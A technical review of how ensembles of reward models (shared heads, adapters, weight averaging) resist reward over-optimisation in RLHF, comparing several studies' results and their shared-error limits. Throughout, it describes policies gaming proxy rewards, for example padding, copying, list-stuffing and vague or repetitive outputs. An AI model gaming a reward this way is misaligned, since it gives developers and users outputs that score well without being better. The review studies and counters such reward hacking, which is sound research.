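|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | k(M + L) | k | yes |
| One network, several heads | M + kL | 1 | yes |
| One network, several adapters | M + k(L + A) | k | yes |
| Averaged weights | M + L | 1 | no |

In the multi-head design, all members share one network, and each adds its own scoring layer of only a few thousand parameters. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained a network of 1.3 billion parameters with three such heads and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. They deliberately made a quarter of the training labels wrong. They then ran PPO for 15 epochs and measured the results with a gold model of 6.7 billion parameters.

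The gold reward rose and then fell with a single reward model. A network with three heads maintained it about as well as three separate reward models did. The network also needed much less training. It took one pass over the data, while the separate models took three passes each, because with only one pass their ensemble failed to prevent over-optimisation. The evidence comes from a single dataset, with three seeds per method. The gold model also belonged to the same model family as the proxies, so it may have missed errors that they had in common.

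Heads on a shared network can't differ much. Once the network's output for each response is fixed, the Bradley-Terry loss of a linear scoring layer has no separate local minima, so with enough training all the heads move towards the same solution. Their disagreement then depends on their random starting weights and on stopping training early. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that using more than three heads may add more noise than useful variety.

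The heads in *RewardUQ* are small networks instead of single layers, and the loss penalises each head for moving away from its own random starting weights. Strong evidence from the comparisons overrides this penalty and brings the heads' scores together, but the heads keep their initial differences where the comparisons provide no evidence. In the paper's tests, the choice of underlying network mattered more than most other design decisions, and networks already tuned for reward modelling made better starting points than general ones.

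A related design, which *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) uses as a baseline, adds a second training phase with a squared-error loss. The spread of the heads' scores then indicates the model's confidence, and PPO balances the usual reward against the lowest score from any head.

### Low-rank adapters

Adapters give each member more freedom than a separate head does. The usual kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it has 16.8 million entries. If A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, together they have about 65,500 entries, or 0.4% as many. Each member of the ensemble has its own A and B throughout the network. This saves memory but not scoring time, since the adapters change the network's internal computations and every member needs its own pass.

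Zhai and colleagues trained five adapters on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model. Together the adapters had roughly 90 million parameters, or 1.25% of the model's total, while five full copies would have 35 billion. The adapters were too similar at first, so the researchers added a term that rewards diversity. They stacked the adapters' A matrices, whose rows point in more independent directions when the adapters differ than when they repeat the same few rows. The number of independent directions is hard to optimise directly, so they used a smooth substitute, the sum of the stack's singular values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares.

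The smallest case has two members whose matrices have one row each. If both rows are (1, 0), the singular values are √2 and 0 and the ratio is 1. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the singular values are 1 and 1 and the ratio is 2/√2, or 1.41. Raising the ratio therefore pushes the two members apart. Calculating the singular values adds training time.

A single, fully fine-tuned reward model reached 68.5% accuracy on comparisons of chat replies, compared with 71.0% for five ordinary adapters and 72.0% for five diversified adapters. Accuracy with a smaller network trained on summaries was 69.7% with or without the diversity term.

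Diverse adapters alone did not prevent over-optimisation. When Zhai and colleagues trained a summarisation policy on the mean of the five scores, the gold reward still fell eventually. The decline disappeared when they subtracted a multiple of the scores' standard deviation from the mean. Before applying this penalty, they reduced each output's standard deviation by the average over all outputs seen so far, so an output lost reward only if the adapters disagreed about it more than usual. The penalty lowered the final proxy reward, and the researchers warn that it can also discourage good but unfamiliar outputs.

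Disagreement between the ensemble members is harder to interpret because the training loss compares their mean score for the preferred answer with their mean score for the rejected one. Only the average has to fit the labels, so a member can be wrong about a comparison as long as the others' scores offset its error.

Zhang and colleagues compared ensembles of three adapters with ensembles of three heads on a 7-billion-parameter network. After PPO, policies trained with adapters averaged 4.35 on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, and those trained with heads averaged 4.20. The margins of error were 0.12 and 0.10, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On another benchmark, every type of ensemble led to a higher win rate than a single reward model.

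They also found that adapters performed poorly on a network that had never learned to predict rewards, so they first fine-tuned the whole network with several heads on one set of comparisons, then trained the adapters and heads on another. Zhai and colleagues, however, got good accuracy without the first step. A developer who finds that adapters alone lag behind full fine-tuning can try both steps.

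### Averaging the weights

Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned several reward models and merged them into one network by averaging each weight across them. They used the resulting model, which they call WARM, as the reward. Training takes as much compute as for any finetune ensemble, but scoring an output takes no more than with a single reward model.

Reward models can be combined by averaging their weights if they all start from the same pretrained network, because fine-tuning doesn't move them far apart. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks usually produces a poor model, because the same computation can sit in different places in each. Ramé and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two reward models gave a model at least as accurate as the two were on average. The shared starting point rules out separately pretrained members, which differ most. To get more variety, the researchers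 started the members from different checkpoints of the supervised fine-tuning run that comes before reward training. Averaging several checkpoints from a single reward training run took less compute but worked less well, since late checkpoints were too alike and early ones too inaccurate.

A small example shows how averaging weights differs from averaging scores. Suppose a reward model responds to a feature, such as a particular phrase, by multiplying a weight that detects the phrase by a weight that adds it to the score. One of five members has learned to do this, and both its weights are 1. The other four members have weights of 0. Averaging the scores gives the phrase an influence of 1/5. Averaging the weights makes each weight 1/5, so the phrase's influence is 1/25. A feature that all five members have learned keeps its full influence either way.

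Weight averaging therefore suppresses patterns that only a few members have learned, including many that come from mislabelled comparisons. Ramé and colleagues tested this by reversing 25% of the training labels. The averaged network reproduced fewer of the reversed labels than averaging the members' scores did, and it was more accurate on summaries from new policies, though by less than a percentage point. Weight averaging does not remove a bias that every member has learned. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), WARM did not stop a bias in the preference data from growing during PPO.

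In reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single reward model. The judge was PaLM-L, the language model that had also labelled the training comparisons. WARM gave better results with six reward models than with two. Using ten delayed the collapse of the reward but didn't raise its peak, possibly because the last four models were less accurate. WARM with two models also beat an average of two models' scores, but the researchers lacked the resources to test score averaging with more models, so it is unclear whether WARM would beat an average of five models' scores.

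Later work has also tried to get the benefits of several networks from a single one. *UMM-RM* (2025) turns a reward model into a mixture of experts, a network with several parallel parts, and then merges the parts back together. Merging doesn't always help, though. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) did not average several trained reward models, but mixed the weights of one image reward model with those of the general network it came from, to preserve that network's general understanding of pictures. No mixture predicted preferences better than the reward model alone.

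With WARM, a developer mainly gives up the ability to measure disagreement between members. The merged network produces one score for each output, so there is no minimum to take and no variance to subtract. If the policy starts producing outputs on which the original members would have disagreed sharply, the merged score won't show it. To monitor for this, a developer can keep the members' weights and have them score a small sample of the policy's outputs every few hundred training steps. This takes little compute, but the policy still trains on the merged score alone.

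Hahami and colleagues recommend another way to estimate uncertainty from a single network. Their method treats the scoring layer's weights as uncertain and uses the training comparisons to calculate how far they could plausibly vary, which gives each output a mean and a variance in one pass. This adds very little computation to running the network, but it covers only the scoring layer, so it can miss errors that arise deeper in the network.

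## Ensembles against single reward models in text generation

Two papers from late 2023 compared ensembles with single reward models for text. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles with a cautious aggregation rule almost eliminated over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles produced better policies than single models did, but that some runs still over-optimised. Later tests are harder for ensembles because they use a single model about as large as the whole ensemble.

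### Labels from a gold model

Coste and colleagues rebuilt the gold-reward experiment with open models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that another project had trained on human preferences. The policy wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers kept one copy of these labels unchanged and reversed 25% of the labels at random in another, to imitate disagreement between annotators. They trained reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters and built finetune ensembles of five. To get the single-model results, they optimised against each of the five members separately and averaged the outcomes. The ensemble is therefore compared with a typical single model rather than the best one.

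With 44-million-parameter members and best-of-12,500 sampling, the ensembles' final gold reward was up to 30% above the single-model average when the labels were exact, and up to 75% above it when a quarter of them were wrong. With exact labels, the researchers had trouble observing over-optimisation within 12,500 outputs. With noisy labels, the gold reward rose and then fell for the single models and the ensemble that used the mean, but did not fall for the ensembles that used the minimum or the variance penalty.

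Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains in gold reward, which depend on where the score has its zero and on how little the single models gained. With noisy labels, the ensemble's chosen answer had a higher gold score than a single model's 57.8% of the time under the mean, 58.3% under the minimum and 58.2% under the variance penalty. The mean finished almost level with the two more cautious rules, even though its gold score had passed its peak.

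In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the final gold reward was much lower because the policy could hardly change. With noisy labels, policies trained with the variance penalty beat those trained on a single model 63.0% of the time. Coste and colleagues extended some runs from 3,000 to 10,000 training steps, and the ensembles' gold reward stayed close to its peak.

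Disagreement among the ensemble members during training helps to explain why the mean did worse. With noisy labels, the variance of their five scores grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy trained on the mean, but by only about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards outputs that some members overrated.

Validation loss did not predict which single reward models would over-optimise. In the best-of-n runs with exact labels, the model with the highest validation loss did not over-optimise, while others with lower losses did. A developer who trains one reward model therefore risks getting a bad seed, and training five and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss does not remove that risk.

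The sample answers are less impressive than the scores. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model named Seattle-Tacoma, then repeatedly called it a "hub" in one paragraph. The policy trained with the variance penalty avoided the repetition but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. The gold model could have missed this kind of mistake too. If so, no proxy trained on its choices would learn to penalise it.

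### Ensemble size, model size and data

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of three, four and five reward models. Four did noticeably better than three, and there was usually little difference between four and five. These results support using four, but Ahmed and colleagues cite the work as a reason to stop at three.

A formula for correlated errors predicts this kind of levelling off. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J members whose errors all have variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of ρ. The error of their mean has variance

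v = σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

If ρ is zero, five members cut the variance to a fifth. If ρ is 0.5, three members cut it to 0.67σ², four to 0.63σ² and five to 0.60σ². Ten members would cut it only to 0.55σ², and no number could cut it below 0.50σ². The formula describes a gradual decline, so chance may account for part of the jump between three and four members. Most of the reinforcement learning comparisons in the experiment used a single policy seed.

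Afrin and Shihab also work out how much extra optimisation an ensemble allows. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and ignoring any error that is the same for every answer to a prompt, the highest mean score in best-of-n overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most √(2v log n) on average. This bound stays the same if log n rises by the same factor that v falls by. With five members and ρ at 0.5, v is 0.6σ², so the ensemble can choose from about 2,150 answers with the same bound as a single model choosing from 100. With ρ at 0.9, v is 0.92σ² and the ensemble can choose from only about 149.

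The ensembles helped at every reward model size that Coste and colleagues tried. With noisy labels and best-of-n sampling, the variance penalty's win rate against single models was 61.3% with 7-million-parameter members, 58.2% with 44 million and 73.8% with 1.3 billion. In reinforcement learning, the figures were 59.0%, 63.0% and 63.1%. Reinforcement learning with the largest members, which were about the size of the policy, took 6,000 steps instead of 3,000 because the policy improved more slowly. Averaging the smallest members barely helped in reinforcement learning, with a win rate of 50.8%.

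The researchers also varied the number of comparisons while keeping the members at 44 million parameters and the noise at 25%. More data raised the gold reward for both single models and ensembles, and ensembles still did better than single models. A developer can therefore expect some benefit from both collecting more data and using an ensemble, at least up to 46,000 comparisons. The result doesn't establish how much extra data would match the gain from an ensemble, because that gain depends on how many errors the members make and how many they share.

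### Human comparisons and separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. The assistant data contained about 44,000 comparisons, and they trained the reward models on half of them. In a third task, the policy summarised news articles, and the reward models were trained on labelled examples to predict whether one text follows from another.

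Eisenstein et al. (2023) fine-tuned each of five pretrained networks five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. A finetune ensemble combines five models from one network, while a pretrain ensemble combines one model from each network. For Reddit summaries, held-out accuracy averaged 65.8% with 220 million parameters, 69.3% with 770 million and 71.4% with 3 billion, and varied little between seeds.

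The reward models' scores diverged under optimisation. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored them on average 2.21 higher than single random summaries. Models from the same pretrained network scored the chosen summaries 1.96 higher than random ones, and models from other networks scored them 1.68 higher. With the best of two summaries, the increases were 0.64, 0.57 and 0.49. The increase measured by models from other networks was therefore about 76% of the selecting model's in both cases, while the gap between the two grew from 0.15 to 0.53 points. Selection for random errors would produce a constant percentage like this.

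During reinforcement learning, the researchers drew five summaries per post from the policy every 2,000 steps and had pairs of reward models rank them. The rankings became less alike as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the two models came from different pretrained networks.

The table shows how often the chosen output beat one from the starting policy, as judged by a larger T5 model trained on the same comparisons as the reward models. The ensembles averaged their members' scores.

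| Task | Size of each model | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, best of 64 | 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, best of 64 | 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant, best of 32 | 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant, best of 32 | 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant, best of 32 | 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

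Both kinds of ensemble beat the single model in every row, and the pretrain ensemble always did best. For summaries, separate pretraining at least doubled the gain from ensembling. For the assistant with 3-billion-parameter members, the finetune ensemble already achieved most of the gain. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* also warns that members fine-tuned from one base model may have correlated errors.

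In reinforcement learning, over-optimisation shows up as a drop in the judge's score when the KL penalty is weakened. The next table gives the judge's average score for Reddit summaries at penalty coefficients of 0.03 and 0.01. The ensembles again average their members' rewards.

| Reward | 220M, 0.03 | 220M, 0.01 | 770M, 0.03 | 770M, 0.01 | 3B, 0.03 | 3B, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | −0.46 | −1.78 | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
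| Finetune ensemble | −0.46 | −1.31 | 1.66 | 1.56 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| Pretrain ensemble | −0.34 | −0.82 | 1.85 | 2.04 | 2.00 | 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, weakening the penalty made the summaries worse under every kind of reward. At 770 million parameters, only the pretrain ensemble still benefited from a weaker penalty. At 3 billion, summary quality had not started to decline under any of the rewards, and both ensembles scored well above the single model. The assistant task followed a similar pattern, except that the 3-billion-parameter single model's score fell from 2.32 to 2.25 when the penalty dropped from 0.025 to 0.01.

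Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison for the largest reward models with the judge that was not trained on the preference data. The ensembles again did better, and their advantage over single models in best-of-n was significant on both tasks. The advantage of separate pretraining over shared pretraining was significant for summaries but not for the assistant. In reinforcement learning, win rates from this judge fell at high KL divergence in cases where those from the T5 judge fell less.

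Ensembles improved results only slightly on the news summaries, and separate pretraining made little difference. The researchers suspect that all the reward models gave high scores to the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

### Why the conclusions differ

The labels are probably the main reason. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, which doesn't favour any particular kind of answer. A reward model trained for five passes over such data can partly memorise individual wrong labels, and how this affects its scores on new answers probably depends on the seed. Combining several models removes some of these errors. Human labels also contain consistent preferences, such as a slight preference for longer summaries. Every member of an ensemble learns these, and Eisenstein and colleagues found several flaws that all members of their ensembles rewarded.

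The studies also used different judges. Coste and colleagues scored answers with the same gold model that had labelled the comparisons, so an answer that exploited the gold model's mistakes counted as a good one. Eisenstein and colleagues saw more over-optimisation with a judge that had not been trained on the reward models' data than with one that had. The results of Coste and colleagues might therefore have looked worse with an independent judge.

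The papers also report different results for the mean as an aggregation rule. It over-optimised in the experiment of Coste and colleagues, but was usually the best rule or close to it in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues. Coste and colleagues went up to best-of-12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, while Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at best-of-64, or 3.2 nats, where over-optimisation was much less likely to appear. Label noise matters too, because the mean did not over-optimise in best-of-n when the labels were exact. In the summary experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, the cautious rules had a slight advantage only with the smallest members, whose scores may have been the noisiest. Together, the results favour a cautious rule when the members are weak, the labels are noisy or the optimisation goes far.

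Training length is a less convincing explanation. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a new policy for 20,000 steps at each penalty and measured the end result, while Coste and colleagues plotted the rewards along runs of 3,000 steps. The step counts aren't directly comparable, because the two projects used different models and datasets. A short run can stop before over-optimisation begins, but Coste and colleagues also trained for 10,000 steps and saw no late collapse. Those longer runs used noisy gold-model labels, so they don't show what would happen with human labels.

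Coste and colleagues compared the ensemble with single models directly, while Eisenstein and colleagues compared each of them with the starting policy. The Bradley-Terry model can roughly convert the second set of win rates into direct comparisons. For summaries with 3-billion-parameter members, the finetune ensemble's win rate of 87.3% means odds of 6.9 to 1, and the single model's 85.3% means odds of 5.8 to 1. The ratio of these odds is 1.18, so the finetune ensemble should beat the single model about 54% of the time. The same calculation gives 61% for the pretrain ensemble. Coste and colleagues measured between 58 and 74% with noisy labels, using finetune ensembles and nearly 200 times as many outputs per prompt. Both teams found a benefit from finetune ensembles, but they disagree about whether it is enough to let a developer stop worrying about over-optimisation.

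### One larger model instead

A developer could spend the memory and computation that an ensemble needs on a larger reward model instead. Coste and colleagues argued that ensembles need fewer resources because a larger model has to be pretrained first. This matters less to a developer who can download pretrained networks in several sizes and only needs resources to fine-tune the reward model and score outputs with it. Those resources grow roughly with the total number of parameters.

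The results of Eisenstein and colleagues allow a rough comparison between ensembles and a single larger model. An ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models has 3.85 billion parameters in total, somewhat more than the single model's 3 billion. For summaries, the single model had a win rate of 85.3%, compared with 85.0% for the pretrain ensemble and 81.4% for the finetune ensemble. For the assistant task, the win rates were 77.9% for the single model, 79.2% for the pretrain ensemble and 77.6% for the finetune ensemble.

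Reinforcement learning gave similar results when each kind of reward used its best KL penalty. On summaries, the scores were 1.73 with the larger model, 1.66 with the finetune ensemble and 2.04 with the pretrain ensemble. On the assistant task, they were 2.32, 2.20 and 2.29 respectively. The finetune ensemble, the only kind most developers can afford, scored lower than the larger model in all four comparisons, though sometimes only slightly.

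Ensembles of very small models did much worse, because an ensemble can't supply an ability that all its members lack. On summaries, even the pretrain ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models (1.1 billion in total) won only 72.1% of comparisons, against 79.2% for a single model with 770 million. In reinforcement learning, the ensemble's best score was −0.34 and the larger model's was 1.51.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation (2024)* compared uncertainty estimates from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models with those from one 7-billion-parameter model, using a method that needs only the single model. The single model's uncertainty was a better sign that the proxy and gold rewards were drifting apart. The paper attributes this to the smaller models having learned the preferences less well. Adding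 more of the smaller models did not fix the ensemble's failures on Reddit summaries.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test at equal size in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained policies against either a single reward model of the policy's own size or three smaller models with about the same total size, such as three models with 410 million parameters each in place of one with 1 billion. The ensemble's reward was the mean of its scores minus a multiple of their standard deviation. A training step took about 7.5 seconds with either setup, so the comparison was also fair in computing time.

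The reinforcement learning method compared each output with the average of eight outputs for the same prompt. A stronger model labelled the training comparisons and judged the final policies. The stronger model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the two smaller policy sizes and GPT-4.1 Nano for the two larger ones. The table gives win rates against reference answers.

| Task | Policy | Before training | Single reward model | Ensemble of three |
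|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Reddit summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Reddit summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Reddit summaries | Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

On summaries, the ensemble did worse in all four settings. The result for Qwen2.5 3B is especially unfavourable because the ensemble had 4.5 billion parameters in total, while the single model had 3 billion. On instructions, the ensemble did better, but only because training against the single model made the policy worse than it was before training. Training against the ensemble prevented this damage but did not clearly improve the policy.

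The worst result came from an ensemble of full-size models, so small members don't explain it. Ono and colleagues gave the Pythia 1B policy an ensemble of three 1-billion-parameter models, and the win rate was 5.9%, even though the ensemble was three times as large as the single model. In one example, the policy trained with an ensemble summarised a post about turning down a date mostly by repeating the word "help". A judge from an unrelated model family also ranked the ensemble's policy below the single model's, with win rates of 3.5% and 13.3%.

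Coste and colleagues found the opposite when they used a similar penalty for instruction following. One likely cause of the difference is that the reward models became poor at scoring the policy's own outputs. Averaged over training, the single 1-billion-parameter Pythia model agreed with the gold model on only 52.9% of pairs of these outputs, barely better than guessing. If the three members of the ensemble were similarly poor, combining them would have recovered little information about quality, and a penalty on disagreement could have pushed the policy towards outputs that all three scored wrongly in the same way.

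These numbers call for caution, partly because Ono and colleagues ran the ensemble as a baseline for their own method, which gives less weight to training signals that a small change in the reward model would reverse. They chose every method's settings by its gold win rate, but researchers usually know their own method best. The ensemble results for the two larger policies and for the instruction task come from a single seed. The gap for Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries is also uncertain, since the standard deviations across three seeds were 3.1 points for the single reward model and 5.3 for the ensemble.

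The table also shows only results from the end of training. The Pythia policy trained on a single reward model peaked at a win rate of 55.8% before falling to 21.0%. A developer who stopped at the peak would gain far more than the ensemble gained in any of these comparisons. Finding the peak requires a trustworthy measure of quality, such as human ratings collected at several points during training.

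*UMM-RM* provides more favourable, though indirect, evidence on ensembles. Its baselines included ensembles of four 1.1-billion-parameter reward models trained on human comparisons. On a test of helpful answers, the mean of the four scores picked the preferred answer 55.0% of the time, compared with 44.6% for a single model. The single model did worse than guessing, so it is a weak point of comparison.

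GPT-4.1 Nano judged policies trained with the paper's merged reward model against policies trained with each alternative. The best version won 36.4% of comparisons against a policy trained on a single model and lost 21.3%, a margin of 15 points, with the rest tied. Against the mean of the four models, it won 22.0% and lost 17.6%, a margin of 4 points. Its margin was 10 points over the variance penalty and 17 over the minimum. If these margins can be compared, the mean was the best ensemble rule here and the minimum was no better than a single model. The ensemble took four times as long to train as one model and 4.04 times as long to score a batch of outputs.

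*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation (2026)* tested evaluators that differ more than the members of most ensembles. It prompted four general language models from different developers, one of which was the policy itself, to judge the policy's solutions, and averaged the log-probabilities they gave to the answer "Yes". The averaged reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but the policy still learned to exploit it. None of the evaluators had been trained on preference comparisons for the task, so the result doesn't carry over directly to trained reward models. Still, it makes it seem less likely that choosing models from different families is enough to prevent over-optimisation.

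The recent tests with trained reward models also used small ones. Ono and colleagues and *UMM-RM* used networks released in 2023 and 2024, none with more than 3 billion parameters, while the image reward model that Ban and colleagues trained in 2026 had 27 billion. Larger reward models make fewer mistakes, which leaves less for an ensemble to correct, but these experiments don't show whether the remaining mistakes would be more or less similar across the ensemble's members.

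Adding preference data helped much more than using an ensemble in the experiments of Ono and colleagues. With 116,000 comparisons, one for each post, the single Pythia reward model produced a policy with a win rate of 21.0%, which rose to 63.3% with about five times as many comparisons. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the win rate rose from 66.9% to 94.5%. Going beyond a million comparisons brought no reliable further gain, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. The gold model supplied the extra labels, so they were cheap. At 50 cents each, 464,000 more human labels would cost $232,000, while training two more reward models on the existing comparisons would require only computing time.

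## Errors that all members share

An ensemble can cancel an error only if the error differs between its members, so a developer needs to know how much of their error all members share.

### How much averaging removes

For k reward models whose errors have variance s² and correlation ρ, the formula that Afrin and Shihab use for the variance of the mean error can be rearranged as

s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

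If each member's error has variance s² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the average error of n members has variance ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/n. The first term comes from the error that the members share, and only the second shrinks as the ensemble grows. With five members, the variance is 0.36s² at ρ = 0.2 and 0.68s² at ρ = 0.6, which is what about 2.8 and 1.5 independent reward models would give, respectively.

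Afrin and Shihab tested real judge models and found that four were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.56. Such measurements can overstate how correlated the members' errors are. Nobody knows the true quality of an open-ended answer, so the researchers used another learned judge's score as the reference, and any mistake in the reference looks like a mistake by every member. Suppose the members' errors have a variance of 1 and a ρ of 0.2, and the reference has an independent error with a variance of 1. The measured variance is then 2 and the measured covariance is 1.2, so ρ appears to be 0.6, and four members equivalent to 2.5 independent ones appear equivalent to only 1.4.

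Two references with unrelated errors solve this problem. The developer measures one member's error against the first reference and another member's error against the second. The covariance between the two measurements is then free of the references' own errors. This method worked in simulations, but good references are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The correlation would not be negative if both judges tracked quality and their errors were unrelated.

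### Correlated error and common bias

Imagine building the same kind of ensemble many times over, with new random seeds and new pretrained networks each time. For a given output, the error of the mean score would vary from one ensemble to the next around some average, b. That average is the bias, and the expected squared error is

b² + s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

A developer can reduce ρ by making the members more independent, for example by pretraining their networks separately. This does nothing about b.

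A larger ensemble can make a biased choice more likely. Suppose a concise answer has a true quality of 1.0 and a padded one 0.5, but reward models overrate padded answers by 1.0 on average. Each score also has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single reward model scores the padded answer higher 64% of the time. The mean of five models does so 79% of the time, and the mean of 50 does so 99% of the time. Without the bias, these figures would be 36%, 21% and 1%.

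Bias shared by all members does harm only when it differs between answers to the same prompt. Such bias makes the members' errors rise and fall together, so it also raises the error correlation, ρ, that a developer measures across a set of outputs. The developer therefore can't tell from a high ρ whether separately pretrained members would help.

### What an ideal ensemble converges to

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves its 1/√k rate for k reward models drawn independently from the same distribution, such as repeated training runs. As k increases, the expected gold reward of a policy optimised on their mean score approaches that of a policy optimised on the distribution's average. The latter policy is ideal only if that average equals the gold reward.

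The theorem also assumes that all scores are bounded and that training finds the exact optimum of the KL-penalised reward. This optimum is an exponential tilting of the starting policy that weights each output by e^(r/β), where r is the output's score and β is the penalty coefficient.

The proof first asks how much the gold reward can change when one reward replaces another. If all scores lie between −B and B, the change is at most

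(e^(2B/β)/β) × S × D,

where S is the standard deviation of the gold reward over the starting policy's outputs and D is the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards over the same outputs. For the mean of k independent members and the average of their distribution, D is typically s/√k, which gives the rate. The paper writes out the last step for unbiased members, but the same argument works for biased ones if their average takes the place of the gold reward in D.

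The exponential factor arises because the policy can make one output up to e^(2B/β) times more likely than before. With B = 1, the constant e^(2B/β)/β is 7.4 at β = 1, 109 at β = 0.5 and about 4.9 billion at β = 0.1. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the constant by nearly 15, so keeping the same guarantee would require 218 times as many members. At β = 0.1 the guarantee is useless, since two gold rewards between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2. This is a worst case, and a real ensemble may converge much faster, but a weaker KL penalty still leaves the policy freer to exploit any remaining errors.

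Which errors count as bias depends on what the members share. In a finetune ensemble, any quirk of the shared pretrained network is part of the bias. A pretrain ensemble averages over different pretrained networks, but its members still learn from the same labels.

The paper's experiments don't include an ensemble. They compare training methods with the ideal policy. Best-of-n came close to it, but PPO fell well short at every KL divergence tested, so the assumption of an exact optimum is more realistic for best-of-n than for PPO.

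### Five exploits that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles improved win rates, but they also compared the outputs of policies trained on the mean of five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter reward models with those of policies trained on each model alone. From reading these outputs, they identified five ways in which the trained policies had moved far from the starting policy and, where preference data existed, from that data too.

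| Task | Feature of the output | In the preference data | After training on the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Share of answers containing a list | about 8% of preferred and rejected answers | about 50% |
| Reddit summaries | Length | preferred summaries slightly longer | doubled |
| Reddit summaries | Longest stretch of text in common with the post | slightly longer in preferred summaries | doubled |
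| News summaries | Length | no preference data | fell quickly |
| News summaries | Share of numbers in the text | no preference data | fell quickly |

The reward for news summaries measured only whether the article supported the summary. A summary that leaves out ages, dates and amounts can't get them wrong, so every member rewarded short, vague summaries.

For the Reddit summaries, the labelers' slight preferences for length and copying became large changes under optimisation. The lists are harder to explain, because they were equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Their rise to about 50% was also less widely shared, occurring with three of the five members and with the ensemble. Three members out of five are enough to decide a median and can easily dominate a mean. Using the minimum might have delayed the rise, but Eisenstein and colleagues tracked these features only for the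 mean.

Their explanation is that ensembles tend to be too confident about outputs unlike the training data. Suppose the training summaries have between 30 and 50 words, and longer ones are slightly better. Five reward models learn to add 0.018, 0.019, 0.020, 0.021 and 0.022 points per word, all of which fit the data well. If a policy writes a 200-word summary, the models score it between 3.1 and 3.7 points above a 30-word one, even if readers lost interest at 60 words. Taking the minimum still gives the padding 3.1 points, and subtracting the standard deviation from the mean leaves 3.2. These cautious ways of combining scores fail because the members disagree only about how much better the long summary is.

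### Finding a shared error

Afrin and Shihab proved that a developer can't detect a shared error from the members' scores alone. If all five members score an answer 2.0, its quality might be 2.0, or it might be 1.0 with every member overrating it by 1.0. The scores, their mean and their disagreement are the same in both cases. The developer needs information from outside the ensemble, and the preference data is a convenient first source.

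Before training the policy, the developer calculates simple statistics for the preferred outputs, the rejected outputs and the starting policy's outputs. Useful statistics include length, the share of outputs with a list, the longest passage copied from the prompt, the share of numbers, the frequency of phrases such as "I'm not sure", and how often outputs open with the same line. During training, the developer regularly samples outputs for a fixed set of prompts and plots the same statistics, with horizontal lines marking the values for preferred and rejected outputs. If 8% of outputs contain a list, a sample of about 200 is enough to measure that share to within 4 percentage points, so a rise to 50% would be obvious long before it got there.

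A statistic needs attention when it moves well outside the range of the preference data. Training is supposed to produce a small move from the rejected value towards the preferred one. But if summaries become twice as long as the preferred ones, the reward model is scoring a kind of output that was rare in its training data. When preferred and rejected outputs have the same value, as with the lists, the data gives no reason for a large change in either direction.

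To find out which members reward the change, the developer next makes a second version of each output that differs only in the suspicious feature, such as the same answer with or without list formatting, and has every member score both. If only one or two members score the version with the feature higher, taking the median or minimum score may solve the problem. If all of them do, no aggregation rule will help. People then have to compare the two versions, because a policy that writes more lists may be giving readers what they want.

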